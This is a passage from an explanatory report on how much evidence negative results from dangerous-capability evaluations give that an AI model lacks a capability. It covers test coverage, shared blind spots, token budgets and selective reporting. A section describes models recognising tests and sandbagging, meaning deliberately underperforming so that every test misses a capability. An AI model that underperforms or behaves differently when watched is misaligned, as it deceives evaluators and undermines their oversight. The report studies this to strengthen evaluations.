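3. The total probability of ten failures at one task is therefore 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5^10, or about 0.98002.
4. For 30 tasks, the probability is 0.98002^30, or about 0.546. The factor for absence is 1 ÷ 0.546, or about 1.8.

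The evidence is weak because there is a 55% chance that a capable model can't solve any of the 30 tasks in the suite, no matter how many times it tries. Adding tasks would strengthen the evidence, as the next table shows.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Factor for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 20 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.8 |
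| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 426 |

A Bayes factor of 20 requires 299 tasks with one attempt each, 199 with two attempts each or 149 with ten. More attempts per task cannot reduce the number of tasks below 149. If new tasks are hard to write and attempts are easy to run, two or three attempts at each task may be a sensible compromise, but most of a hundred would be wasted.

These figures apply to tasks drawn at random from the wider pool. Evaluators can get stronger evidence by choosing the dangerous tasks that a capable model would be most likely to solve, because each failure would then be more surprising if the model had the capability.

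Repeated attempts are more valuable if the claim covers only the 30 tasks in the suite. Suppose absence means that none of them can be solved, and presence means that exactly one can be solved half the time. The chance of failing that task ten times would be 1 in 1,024, so the same 300 failures would favor absence by a factor of 1,024. If the solvable task were solved only 1 time in 100, the factor would be 1.1, and only more attempts at each task could raise it. A developer could therefore report 20, 1.8 or 1,024 from identical results, so readers need to know which claim the number supports.

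### Prompt families and the design effect

Prompts often come in families, because evaluators write a few templates and then vary the wording. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of grouping, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. Kaur calculates that, at a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. Three hundred prompts are then worth about 158 or 88 independent ones, and the Bayes factor of 20 falls to about 4.9 or 2.4.

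Kaur acknowledges that this shortcut is approximate. The design effect describes how grouping increases the variance of an average, but a Bayes factor for an all-negative result depends on the probability of no successes, which can differ between suites with the same correlation. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With an average rate of 1 in 100 and a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a Bayes factor of 8.2 for 30 families of 10 and 4.4 for 12 families of 25. The shortcut understates the evidence here, but the evidence is still much weaker than a Bayes factor of 20 would suggest.

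The correlation is also hard to estimate when every attempt fails, because the results don't vary. Evaluators would have to estimate it from models that sometimes succeed on the same suite, or assume a cautious upper limit. The choice matters a great deal. In the example where 2% of tasks were solvable half the time, the correlation between attempts at the same task was about 0.5, far above Kaur's illustrative 0.1.

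### Hierarchical models

The main remedy for these problems is a hierarchical model, which groups attempts by task, tasks by topic, and topics by broader domain. The model estimates a success rate at each level and how much the rates vary. When a task has few attempts, the model moves that task's estimate towards the average for similar tasks. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it is a compromise between treating all tasks as identical and treating them as unrelated.

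Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES, a software package and set of methods, to apply this approach to AI evaluations. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two domains' scores. That estimate is better for a safety claim because the number of questions in a domain may reflect how easy they were to write.

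They also compared three statistical models of the GAIA results. The beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, was expected to predict new data better than the two simpler models. They recommend this type of model for agent tasks, where all-or-nothing results are common.

Evaluators could use such a model to calculate a Bayes factor for absence. The presence hypothesis would then describe both the average success rate and how success rates vary across tasks. As with the correlation within prompt families, evaluators would have to estimate this variation from AI systems that sometimes succeed, and they should settle on the estimate before they test the new system.

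The assumed variation across tasks also affects how much a success on one task raises the estimated success rate for that task. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, and the evaluator assumes an average success rate of 1 in 100 across tasks. If the assumed distribution is Beta(1, 99), which puts most tasks within a few percentage points of 1%, the estimate for this task is 3.6%. If it is Beta(0.02, 1.98), under which nearly all tasks are practically impossible and a few are quite solvable, the estimate is 25%. Where one route is enough for harm, the lower estimate could hide the most important result in the suite, so evaluators should publish the raw counts for any task with a success.

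HiBayES (Luettgau et al.) suggests that two AI models perform equivalently if the range of plausible success rates for one lies entirely inside the range for the other. This rule is too weak to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a harmless older model fails all 1,000 of its attempts and a new model fails all ten of its attempts. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the 95% ranges are 0 to 0.3% for the older model and 0 to 24% for the new one. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, even though the new model might succeed in one attempt out of five. A better rule would require the whole range for the new model to lie below the threshold rate.

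### Tasks that the suite leaves out

A hierarchical model can't supply evidence about a type of task that nobody tested. Its estimate for that type comes from the other tasks and an assumption that the untested type resembles them. If an AI system is dangerous only at tasks outside the suite, its failures inside the suite are as probable as a harmless system's, so the Bayes factor comparing those two hypotheses is 1.

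In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps of this kind in public benchmarks. They used a language model to compare 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and checked the model against human judgments. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for made-up answers and 31.2% for unreliable performance. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

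This result is less surprising given that the questions came from six general benchmarks designed for other purposes, including tests of academic knowledge, common sense and social bias. The study shows that a developer couldn't fill these gaps by adding many public benchmark results to a safety argument, but it doesn't show that developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations have the same gaps.

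The model by Bova and colleagues shows how a gap in the tests weakens negative results. It gives each level of danger a sensitivity, which measures how intensively the tests probe that level. If the sensitivity from the danger threshold to a system's true level totals S, the chance that every test above the threshold misses the system is e^(−S). A system below the threshold always fails those tests, so the Bayes factor for absence is e^S. When S is 3, the factor is about 20. If a gap removes half of that total, the factor falls to about 4.5. For a system only just above the threshold, S is small even without a gap, so negative results barely help to rule out such a system.

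Their model assumes that dangers fall on a single scale and that the sensitivity is known. Neither is likely in practice, so the model is more useful for planning than for calculating a publishable number. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate of a system's abilities and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators don't leave large ranges unexamined.

A suite can also cover the right topics with unrepresentative prompts. Kaur compared two red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur notes that most real users are not attackers, so the prompts might still resemble real attacks. Nobody can check this, because there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.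 An evaluator can't use a clean record on the benchmark to limit the estimated rate of harm after release without justifying some link between the benchmark prompts and those the system will receive in use.

Better coverage also wouldn't help with a blind spot common to every test, which needs separate treatment.

### Does the evidence carry over to a new model?

Because developers release new versions often and repeating a full evaluation is expensive, they may want to count an older model's failures as evidence about its successor. This treats the two models as exchangeable, although the developer has usually tried to make the new one more capable.

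A cyber test shows how badly this can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to find out whether models can break into a well-defended system without human help. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

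The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions limit what the successes imply about attacks on real companies, but they don't justify assuming that a new model will fail where the old one did.

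The newer models' successes also make the older model's failures more informative. The AI Security Institute had not planted a way into the network, so until a model succeeded, the task might have been impossible, and failing it would have been no evidence that a model lacked the capability. GPT-6.2 Astra can now serve as a positive control, showing that the task can be done. It succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its success rate under the test conditions at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. Each failure by GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions would therefore be at least 4.5 times as likely if Sol lacked the capability as if it matched Astra's success rate. A failure would be much weaker evidence against a success rate of 1 in 100.

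Results from an older model should enter the calculation through the prior odds for the new one. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that the current model lacks a capability and thinks the next version has a 30% chance of gaining it. Before any tests of the next version, the probability that it lacks the capability is 0.99 × 0.7, or 69%. Being 99.9% sure about the current model would raise this only to 70%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the change between versions, which further tests of the current model cannot reduce. The running Bayes factor should therefore start again at 1 for each new model.

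The 30% is invented, and a good estimate would need a record of how often earlier versions gained new capabilities. In cybersecurity, recent results suggest the chance can be high. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had broken into a much harder one. Capabilities in other areas may change more slowly.

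Luettgau and colleagues suggest, as future work, that hierarchical models could use one AI system's results to predict those of another from the same developer. Such a method would have to allow for large jumps between versions. If it assumed that related systems perform similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have led it to predict that GPT-6 Astra would fail too.

A stronger model's failures are better evidence about a weaker model than the reverse. If a developer's best model fails despite thorough elicitation, a smaller model with the same training data and tools probably lacks the capability too, and may need fewer tests of its own. The evaluator must first check that the best model is also stronger at the tasks being tested, because a model with higher overall scores can still be worse at some tasks.

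## What if every test can miss the capability for the same reason?

A test suite can cover every relevant type of task and still miss a capability if a single fault makes the model fail all of them. This is a shared failure. For example, if the testing software ends each attempt after an hour and a capable model would need three hours per task, the model will fail every task, however many tasks or attempts the evaluators add.

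### The limit on the evidence

Let s be the probability that the whole suite would miss the capability if it were present. As before, q1 is the success rate per attempt if the capability is present and the suite works.

1. With probability s, the suite is blind and a capable model fails every attempt.
2. With probability 1 − s, the suite works, and a capable model fails all n attempts with probability (1 − q1)^n.
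3. The total probability of n failures under presence is therefore s + (1 − s) × (1 − q1)^n.
4. If the capability is absent and the scorer raises no false alarms, n failures are certain. The Bayes factor for absence is 1 ÷ [s + (1 − s) × (1 − q1)^n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but s stays the same, so the factor can never exceed 1/s. False alarms can't raise this limit, because they make a clean record less probable when the capability is absent.

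With a threshold rate of 1 in 100, 299 failures seemed to give a factor of 20. If s, the chance that every test would miss a capability that is present for the same reason, is 0.1, they give about 7. Another 299 failures raise the factor to 9.8, and further failures can never raise it past 10. An evaluator who began with a 50% belief in absence can therefore never get above 91%, and one who began at 10% can never get above 53%.

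The next table shows how a shared failure reduces factors that an evaluator calculated without allowing for one.

| s | Calculated factor of 20 | Calculated factor of 100 | Calculated factor of 900 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.6 | 91 | 474 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The error is greatest when evaluators multiply the factors from several suites. Ten suites with a factor of 3 each appear to give 3^10, or 59,049. If there is a 10% chance that one fault makes every suite miss the capability, the combined factor is 2.5 after one suite, 5 after two, 7.5 after three and 9 after four. The other six suites raise it only to about 10.

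A shared failure also breaks the guarantee for evaluators who stop testing when the Bayes factor reaches 20. That rule should clear a model at the threshold rate at most 5% of the time. If the probability of a shared failure, s, is 0.1, the rule clears such a model 14.5% of the time, because a suite that can't detect the capability always produces a clean record.

A regulator who requires a factor of 100 therefore needs s to be below 1%, because otherwise no number of failed attempts is enough. Once s is low enough, it adds only modestly to the testing required. At a threshold of 1 in 100, reaching a factor of 100 takes 459 failures if s is zero and 527 if s is 0.5%.

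### When a clean record is itself a warning

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same limit in cryptography. Many security systems need very large prime numbers, and a common test for them catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of accepting a non-prime to at most 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. The real error rate can't fall below that, however often the program repeats the test. Error-correcting memory would help far more than further repetitions.

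In other cases, extra agreement weakens the evidence. Gunn and colleagues consider police identity parades in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of parades, the procedure is biased, and 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. With a 50% prior, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls. Witnesses are normally so unreliable that a long run of agreement suggests the parade was biased.

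This reversal can't happen to an all-negative result if absence means a success rate of zero and the scorer never records a false success, because every attempt by a model without the capability is then recorded as a failure. It can happen if a working scorer sometimes records false successes. Suppose it does so in 1 of every 1,000 failed attempts, and there is a 10% chance, whether or not the model is capable, that a software fault records every attempt as a failure. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the factor for absence peaks at about 6.4 after about 420 recorded failures and falls to 1.4 after 3,000. A working scorer should have recorded about three false successes by then, so the lack of any suggests that the scorer is broken.

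Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, show how severe the effect can be for safety-critical software. They model an "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each output is correct, and assume that a faulty oracle passes everything. In one example, an expert begins 99.6% confident that the software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 uses. After 17,921 tests without a recorded failure, the expert's confidence drops to 67%, because the clean record raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%, and in this example a faulty oracle tends to go with faulty software.

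Littlewood and Wright found such cases through a numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. They also prove that in their model a clean test record can't reduce confidence that the software never fails, which corresponds to the claim that an AI system never succeeds.

### Weak elicitation, short budgets and faulty scorers

Every negative result in a suite depends on some of the same assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three for evaluations of existing models: the list of threats is complete, the proxy tasks are suitable, and the elicitation is adequate. Suppose each has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, and the failure of any one would hide the capability. Then s is about 14%, and the Bayes factor can't exceed about 7.

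Researchers have measured elicitation more than the other possible shared causes of failure. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR has shown that changing the elicitation makes much more difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model version. If evaluators use the same weak prompts and tools throughout, they could miss the capability on every task.

Elicitation depends partly on how much computing a model may use on each attempt. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits well above the usual ones. They deliberately used simple methods: more tokens, automatic summaries when the text grew too long, and repeated chances to submit an answer. They tested six models on five benchmarks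 outside cybersecurity, and the table gives the average gain from extending the token limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
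| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks had little room for improvement, partly because their usual limits were already high. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Even so, an evaluator using the usual limits on those benchmarks would have underestimated several models.

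The cybersecurity results matter more for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues also examined ten models' results on 71 hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so a model that failed an exercise might have solved it with more tokens. Newer models also tended to solve harder tasks when they had large budgets. If evaluators keep the same limit, they may therefore miss more of what each new generation can do.

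Feedback can also increase the benefit of a larger limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger limit added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. A real attacker often gets such feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked. A suite that allows one submission and gives no feedback may therefore test a weaker attacker than the one the safety claim is about.

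These measurements make a very small s hard to defend for any suite with tight limits, especially in cybersecurity. They don't provide a value for s, though. A gain of 12 points in an average score doesn't mean that a suite has a 12% chance of missing a capability entirely.

Scorers can cause shared failures as well. If a scorer misses half of all successes at random, evaluators can compensate with more attempts. But a scorer that looks for the answer in the wrong file will reject every success, however many attempts they make. Evaluators can easily check for this by giving the scorer a correct solution they wrote themselves.

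### Models that recognise tests or underperform

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the interaction was for a practical purpose or for assessment. They calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test record a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

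The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, because the question alerts them to the possibility of a test. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The figures also don't show whether a model would act on what it noticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two relevant studies. One found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. The other found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A recognition score of 0.89 therefore doesn't justify setting s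 at 0.89.

Some models might score below their true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The model need not plan this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that developers could cause it by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only hiding it. People could also deliberately train a model to underperform.

Sandbagging could affect every kind of test at once. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being evaluated. The capability then affects the results only through that strategy, so all the results together can't reveal more about the capability than the strategy does. If a capable model's strategy is to fail whatever an incapable one would fail, the results provide no information, however many test suites the evaluators run.

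### Can evaluators estimate s?

The obvious check is to run the suite on positive controls. If it detects the capability in all ten of ten controls, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is still 26%, which puts the limit at about 4. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 controls with no misses. Running the same ten models thousands of times wouldn't help, because a fault that hides the capability in a model would hide it on every run. Few developers will have even ten suitable controls for a rare and dangerous capability.

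The new model must also behave as the controls do. A control can reveal a broken scorer, a missing tool or an impossible task, since these would affect any model, but it can't reveal that the prompts suit the control better than the new model, or that only the new model recognises the test. Li and colleagues' results make this especially concerning when the control is an older model.

Evaluators can also increase the token limit. If the success rate is still rising, the limit was too low. But if a model has never succeeded, a success rate that stays at zero could mean either that it lacks the capability or that it would start to succeed just beyond the limit. Measuring partial progress is more informative. McFadyen and colleagues scored one simulated network attack by 32 steps, so they could see improvement even in models that didn't finish.

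Training the model on examples of the task can also bring out hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply the examples. It can't work for a method of attack that no human has discovered.

These checks rule out some causes, but estimating the chance of the rest still takes some judgement. An evaluator who is unsure of s should use its average. If 1% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 15.5% and the limit is about 6.5. Averaging the two limits, 100 and 3.3, would give about 52, which is far too high. Leaving s out to avoid this judgement means assuming that it is zero.

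Past mistakes are a rough guide to how small s could plausibly be. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

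By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many don't lead to retraction. On the other hand, a flaw in an evaluation might not hide the capability. If the chance of a flaw that hides it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the limit on the Bayes factor is between 100 and 1,000. An evaluator who claims a higher limit would need to explain why this evaluation is more reliable than most published science.

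Expert review doesn't remove the problem. Physicists once estimated that a particle collider in New York had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was also reassuring, but as Ord and colleagues point out, the experts had missed the flaw.

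### Varied evidence

A second method can raise the limit on the Bayes factor if it would fail for different reasons. If two methods have independent blind spots and would miss a capability with probabilities s1 and s2, both miss it with probability s1 × s2, so the limit becomes 1/(s1 × s2). If s1 and s2 are both 10%, the limit is 100.

Using a different method can therefore add more evidence than repeating the same one. With a 10% blind spot, 299 failures gave a factor of about 7, and doubling the attempts raised it to 9.8. If the second 299 failures instead come from a method with an independent 10% blind spot, the combined factor is about 48. The ten suites with a factor of 3 each would together give a factor of about 9,500 if each had a separate 10% blind spot, compared with 10 if they shared one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to evidence in criminal cases, makes the related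 point that doubt about the evidence greatly weakens a single very strong item but has little effect on ten independent weak ones.

However, the methods are unlikely to be completely independent. If c is the probability of a remaining common cause that would make every method miss the capability, the limit for two methods is 1 ÷ [c + (1 − c) × s1 × s2]. The table assumes that each method also has its own 10% blind spot.

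| Number of methods | Limit if c = 0 | Limit if c = 1% | Limit if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 20 |

A 1% common cause halves the limit for two methods, and with any number of methods the limit can't exceed 1/c.

Littlewood and Wright studied this problem by combining two arguments about the same software. One rests on 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other on a formal check that the software matches its specification. Each can mislead, because the test oracle or the specification may be wrong. In their most favourable example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt that the failure rate is low enough, and the two together leave 4.5%.

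That result depends on an unusual assumption in Littlewood and Wright's probabilities, which make a faulty specification less likely when the oracle is faulty. If the two faults are independent and everything else stays the same, the remaining doubt is about 7%. If the link is equally strong but positive, so that the faults tend to occur together, the remaining doubt is about 9%, and the second argument removes only about a quarter of the original doubt. A positive link is more realistic, because someone who misunderstands what the software should do may write both a bad specification and a bad oracle. When the link is strong enough, Littlewood and Wright find cases where adding a successful second argument slightly increases the doubt.

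The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, used more varied evidence. Critics feared that the collider might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by natural cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, the survival of certain dense stars shows that it would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues judged the combination much stronger than any one argument, though they still thought the stakes called for further analysis.

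Evaluators of AI models need to ask which causes of failure two methods share. An automated suite and a trial with human users may differ in tools and scoring, but both depend on the model's answers, so sandbagging could defeat both. Training the model on the task addresses some sandbagging, but it doesn't help if both methods rely on the same incomplete list of threats. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could add a different kind of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can use such methods only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

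## What if the tests and the analysis were not fixed in advance?

Even a varied set of tests can mislead if a developer sees the results before deciding which to publish or what counts as a success. Bayes factors are known for allowing flexible research because they remain valid when researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop, as long as they report everything collected up to that point. That flexibility doesn't extend to leaving some results out, or to choosing the hypotheses, danger threshold or scoring rule to fit what they found.

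### Posterior-hacking

Researchers who try different analyses until a p-value falls below 0.05 are "p-hacking". Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, argues that the same tricks work on Bayesian analyses. For example, Simonsohn and two colleagues had run an experiment to show how easily researchers can produce false results. They "found" that listening to a song about being 64 made students 1.4 years younger. They got this result by peeking at the data, dropping a condition and picking a convenient control variable. A Bayesian analysis of the selected data supported the effect about as strongly as the ordinary analysis did.

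Simonsohn also simulated experiments with no real effect. A researcher who tested 20 people per group, checked the result, and added ten more if necessary got a p-value below 0.01 in 1.7% of experiments and a Bayes factor above 3 for an effect in 1.8%. When the researcher could also pick the best of three outcome measures, drop a condition, and drop outliers, the rates rose to 20.1% and 20.8%. Most of that increase came from choosing what to report rather than from stopping early. A rate of 20.8% is below the one-in-three limit that Ville's inequality sets for a Bayes factor of 3, but that limit covers only the choice of when to stop, so a researcher with more outcomes to choose from could exceed it.

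Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, agrees and explains the error in Bayesian terms. The likelihood has to describe how the data reached the reader. Suppose a dishonest assistant repeats an experiment for as long as it takes to get a measurement close to 20, and hands over only that one. The assistant would have delivered a measurement near 20 whatever the true value was, so its probability is the same under every hypothesis, and the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1. A reader who ignored how the measurement was selected would mistake it for strong evidence that the true value is near 20.

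Classic statements of the Bayesian view do exclude such cases, though Giordano thinks readers often miss this. One from 1963 describes a naturalist who wants to count the lions drinking at a watering hole but is chased away by lions before any of them drinks. The resulting count of zero is no evidence that lions don't drink there. The writers couldn't think of a serious example, but tests of AI agents could supply one. If a capable model is more likely to crash the test environment, and evaluators discard crashed runs, the runs they keep will contain too few successes.

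### Five negative suites out of ten

Suppose a developer publishes results from five evaluation suites, all negative. Each suite would independently miss the capability half the time if it were present, and never gives a false positive. At face value, the Bayes factor for absence is 1 ÷ 0.5^5, or 32. Now suppose the developer ran ten suites and had decided to publish any five that came out negative.

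1. If the capability is absent, all ten suites are negative, so the developer can certainly publish five.
2. If the capability is present, the developer can publish five whenever at least five of the ten suites miss it. The probability of that is 638 ÷ 1,024, or 62%.
3. The factor for absence is therefore 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6.

An evaluator who started at 50% should end at about 62% confidence in absence, not the 97% that the published results suggest. The number of suites behind the five makes a large difference:

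| Suites run | Factor for absence from five published negatives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 6 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 1.06 |

A single extra suite reduces the factor by more than two-thirds. A developer who kept running suites until five were negative, with no limit, would be in the same position as Giordano's assistant, and the factor would be 1.

Readers usually don't know how many suites the developer ran, but they can average over the possibilities, as they would for a possible shared failure. If there is a 10% chance that the developer ran ten suites and reported only five negative results, and a 90% chance that it ran only five suites, the Bayes factor is about 11. A small suspicion of selection therefore removes most of the evidence, even if the developer was honest.

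Leaving results out doesn't make the calculation wrong if the choice of which to omit didn't depend on what they were. If the developer had named the five suites before running any, a factor of 32 would be correct for those five. The full record would still be far more informative. The factor for all ten would be 1,024 if the other five suites were also negative, and zero if any of them had detected the capability.

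Selection can also happen inside a suite. Suppose developers try a model on 100 candidate tasks, build a suite from the ones it failed, and then run that suite as the official test. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, it is certain to fail the whole suite, so that result is no evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Moving the threshold or the scoring rule

Suppose a model succeeds three times in 1,000 attempts, and absence means a success rate of 1 in 1,000. If the evaluator set the danger threshold at 1 in 200 beforehand, the Bayes factor for absence is 0.44, which slightly favours presence. If the evaluator raises the threshold to 1 in 100 after seeing the results, the factor becomes 8.3, and at 1 in 50 it is about 26,000.

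All of these figures are calculated correctly. The last one shows that the model is very unlikely to have a success rate of 1 in 50, but that offers little reassurance to someone who considers a rate of 1 in 200 dangerous. If the developer publishes the raw counts, readers can at least correct for this kind of choice by recalculating the factor at their own threshold.

They can't do the same for a change in scoring unless they also have the transcripts. Evaluators have good reason to check an unexpected success, but they may not check the failures as carefully. If reviewers re-read only the recorded successes and dismiss half of the genuine ones, 299 recorded failures give a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20 at a threshold of 1 in 100. Reviewers could reduce the problem by mixing the successes with a random sample of failures and judging them all without knowing the original scores.

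### How far selection moved the evidence for extrasensory perception

Research on extrasensory perception is a useful test of these methods because most scientists are confident that the effect doesn't exist. *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of recent extrasensory perception experiments* (Rouder, Morey and Province, 2013) reanalysed studies that Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio had pooled in 2010. The full set favoured psychic ability by about 6 billion to 1. However, experiments that used manual randomisation showed larger effects than those that used a computer, which suggested a flaw in the manual procedure. Removing the manual studies and adding some that the 2010 analysis had omitted reduced the evidence to at most 330 to 1.

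Decisions about which studies to count reduced the Bayes factor by a factor of about 18 million. Rouder, Morey and Province found even 330 to 1 unpersuasive, because there is no plausible mechanism and because failed replications are almost certainly missing. Storm and two colleagues replied in *Testing the Storm et al. (2010) meta-analysis using Bayesian and frequentist approaches* (2013) that they had used the same Bayesian approach and it upheld their case. The critics' exclusion seems reasonable, since poor randomisation could create a false effect. But they made it after the results were public, so a believer could accuse them of choosing it for its effect on the answer.

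Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing future events have similar problems. In the first experiment, participants did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with neutral or emotional ones, and Bem's final tally included only the erotic pictures. Rouder and Morey objected to this. They also left three of the nine experiments out of their own analysis because, they argued, nobody could say beforehand which direction the effect should take. The psychology blog Replication Index later pointed out that Bem's fifth experiment combined two datasets and the sixth combined three, which Bem's article didn't mention.

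### Can statistics restore the missing results?

Meta-analysts use selection models to correct for unpublished studies. These models estimate how much less likely researchers were to publish some results than others. For example, if the published studies include many p-values just below 0.05 and few just above it, non-significant studies are probably missing, so the model lowers its estimate of the effect. Another method checks whether small studies report larger effects, as they would if they were published only when their results were striking. It then estimates what an extremely precise study would have found.

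Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, combine both approaches in a method called RoBMA. It extends the model-averaged approach described earlier to 36 models, which also differ in the kind of publication bias they assume. Models that predict the published results better get more weight. They tried several versions on Bem's nine experiments:

| Assumed form of publication bias | Factor for absence |
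|---|---|
| Significant results favoured, in either direction | 0.010 |
| As above, or results in the expected direction favoured | 0.52 |
| Small studies exaggerate the effect | 4.4 |
| All of these | 2.1 |

The same nine results favour precognition by 98 to 1 or its absence by more than 4 to 1, depending on how the analyst thinks studies went missing. Using a narrower prior, which Bem and colleagues recommended, also changes the full method's Bayes factor from 2.1 to 0.71. The data support the presence of some publication bias by about 16 to 1, but nine estimates are too few to identify its form.

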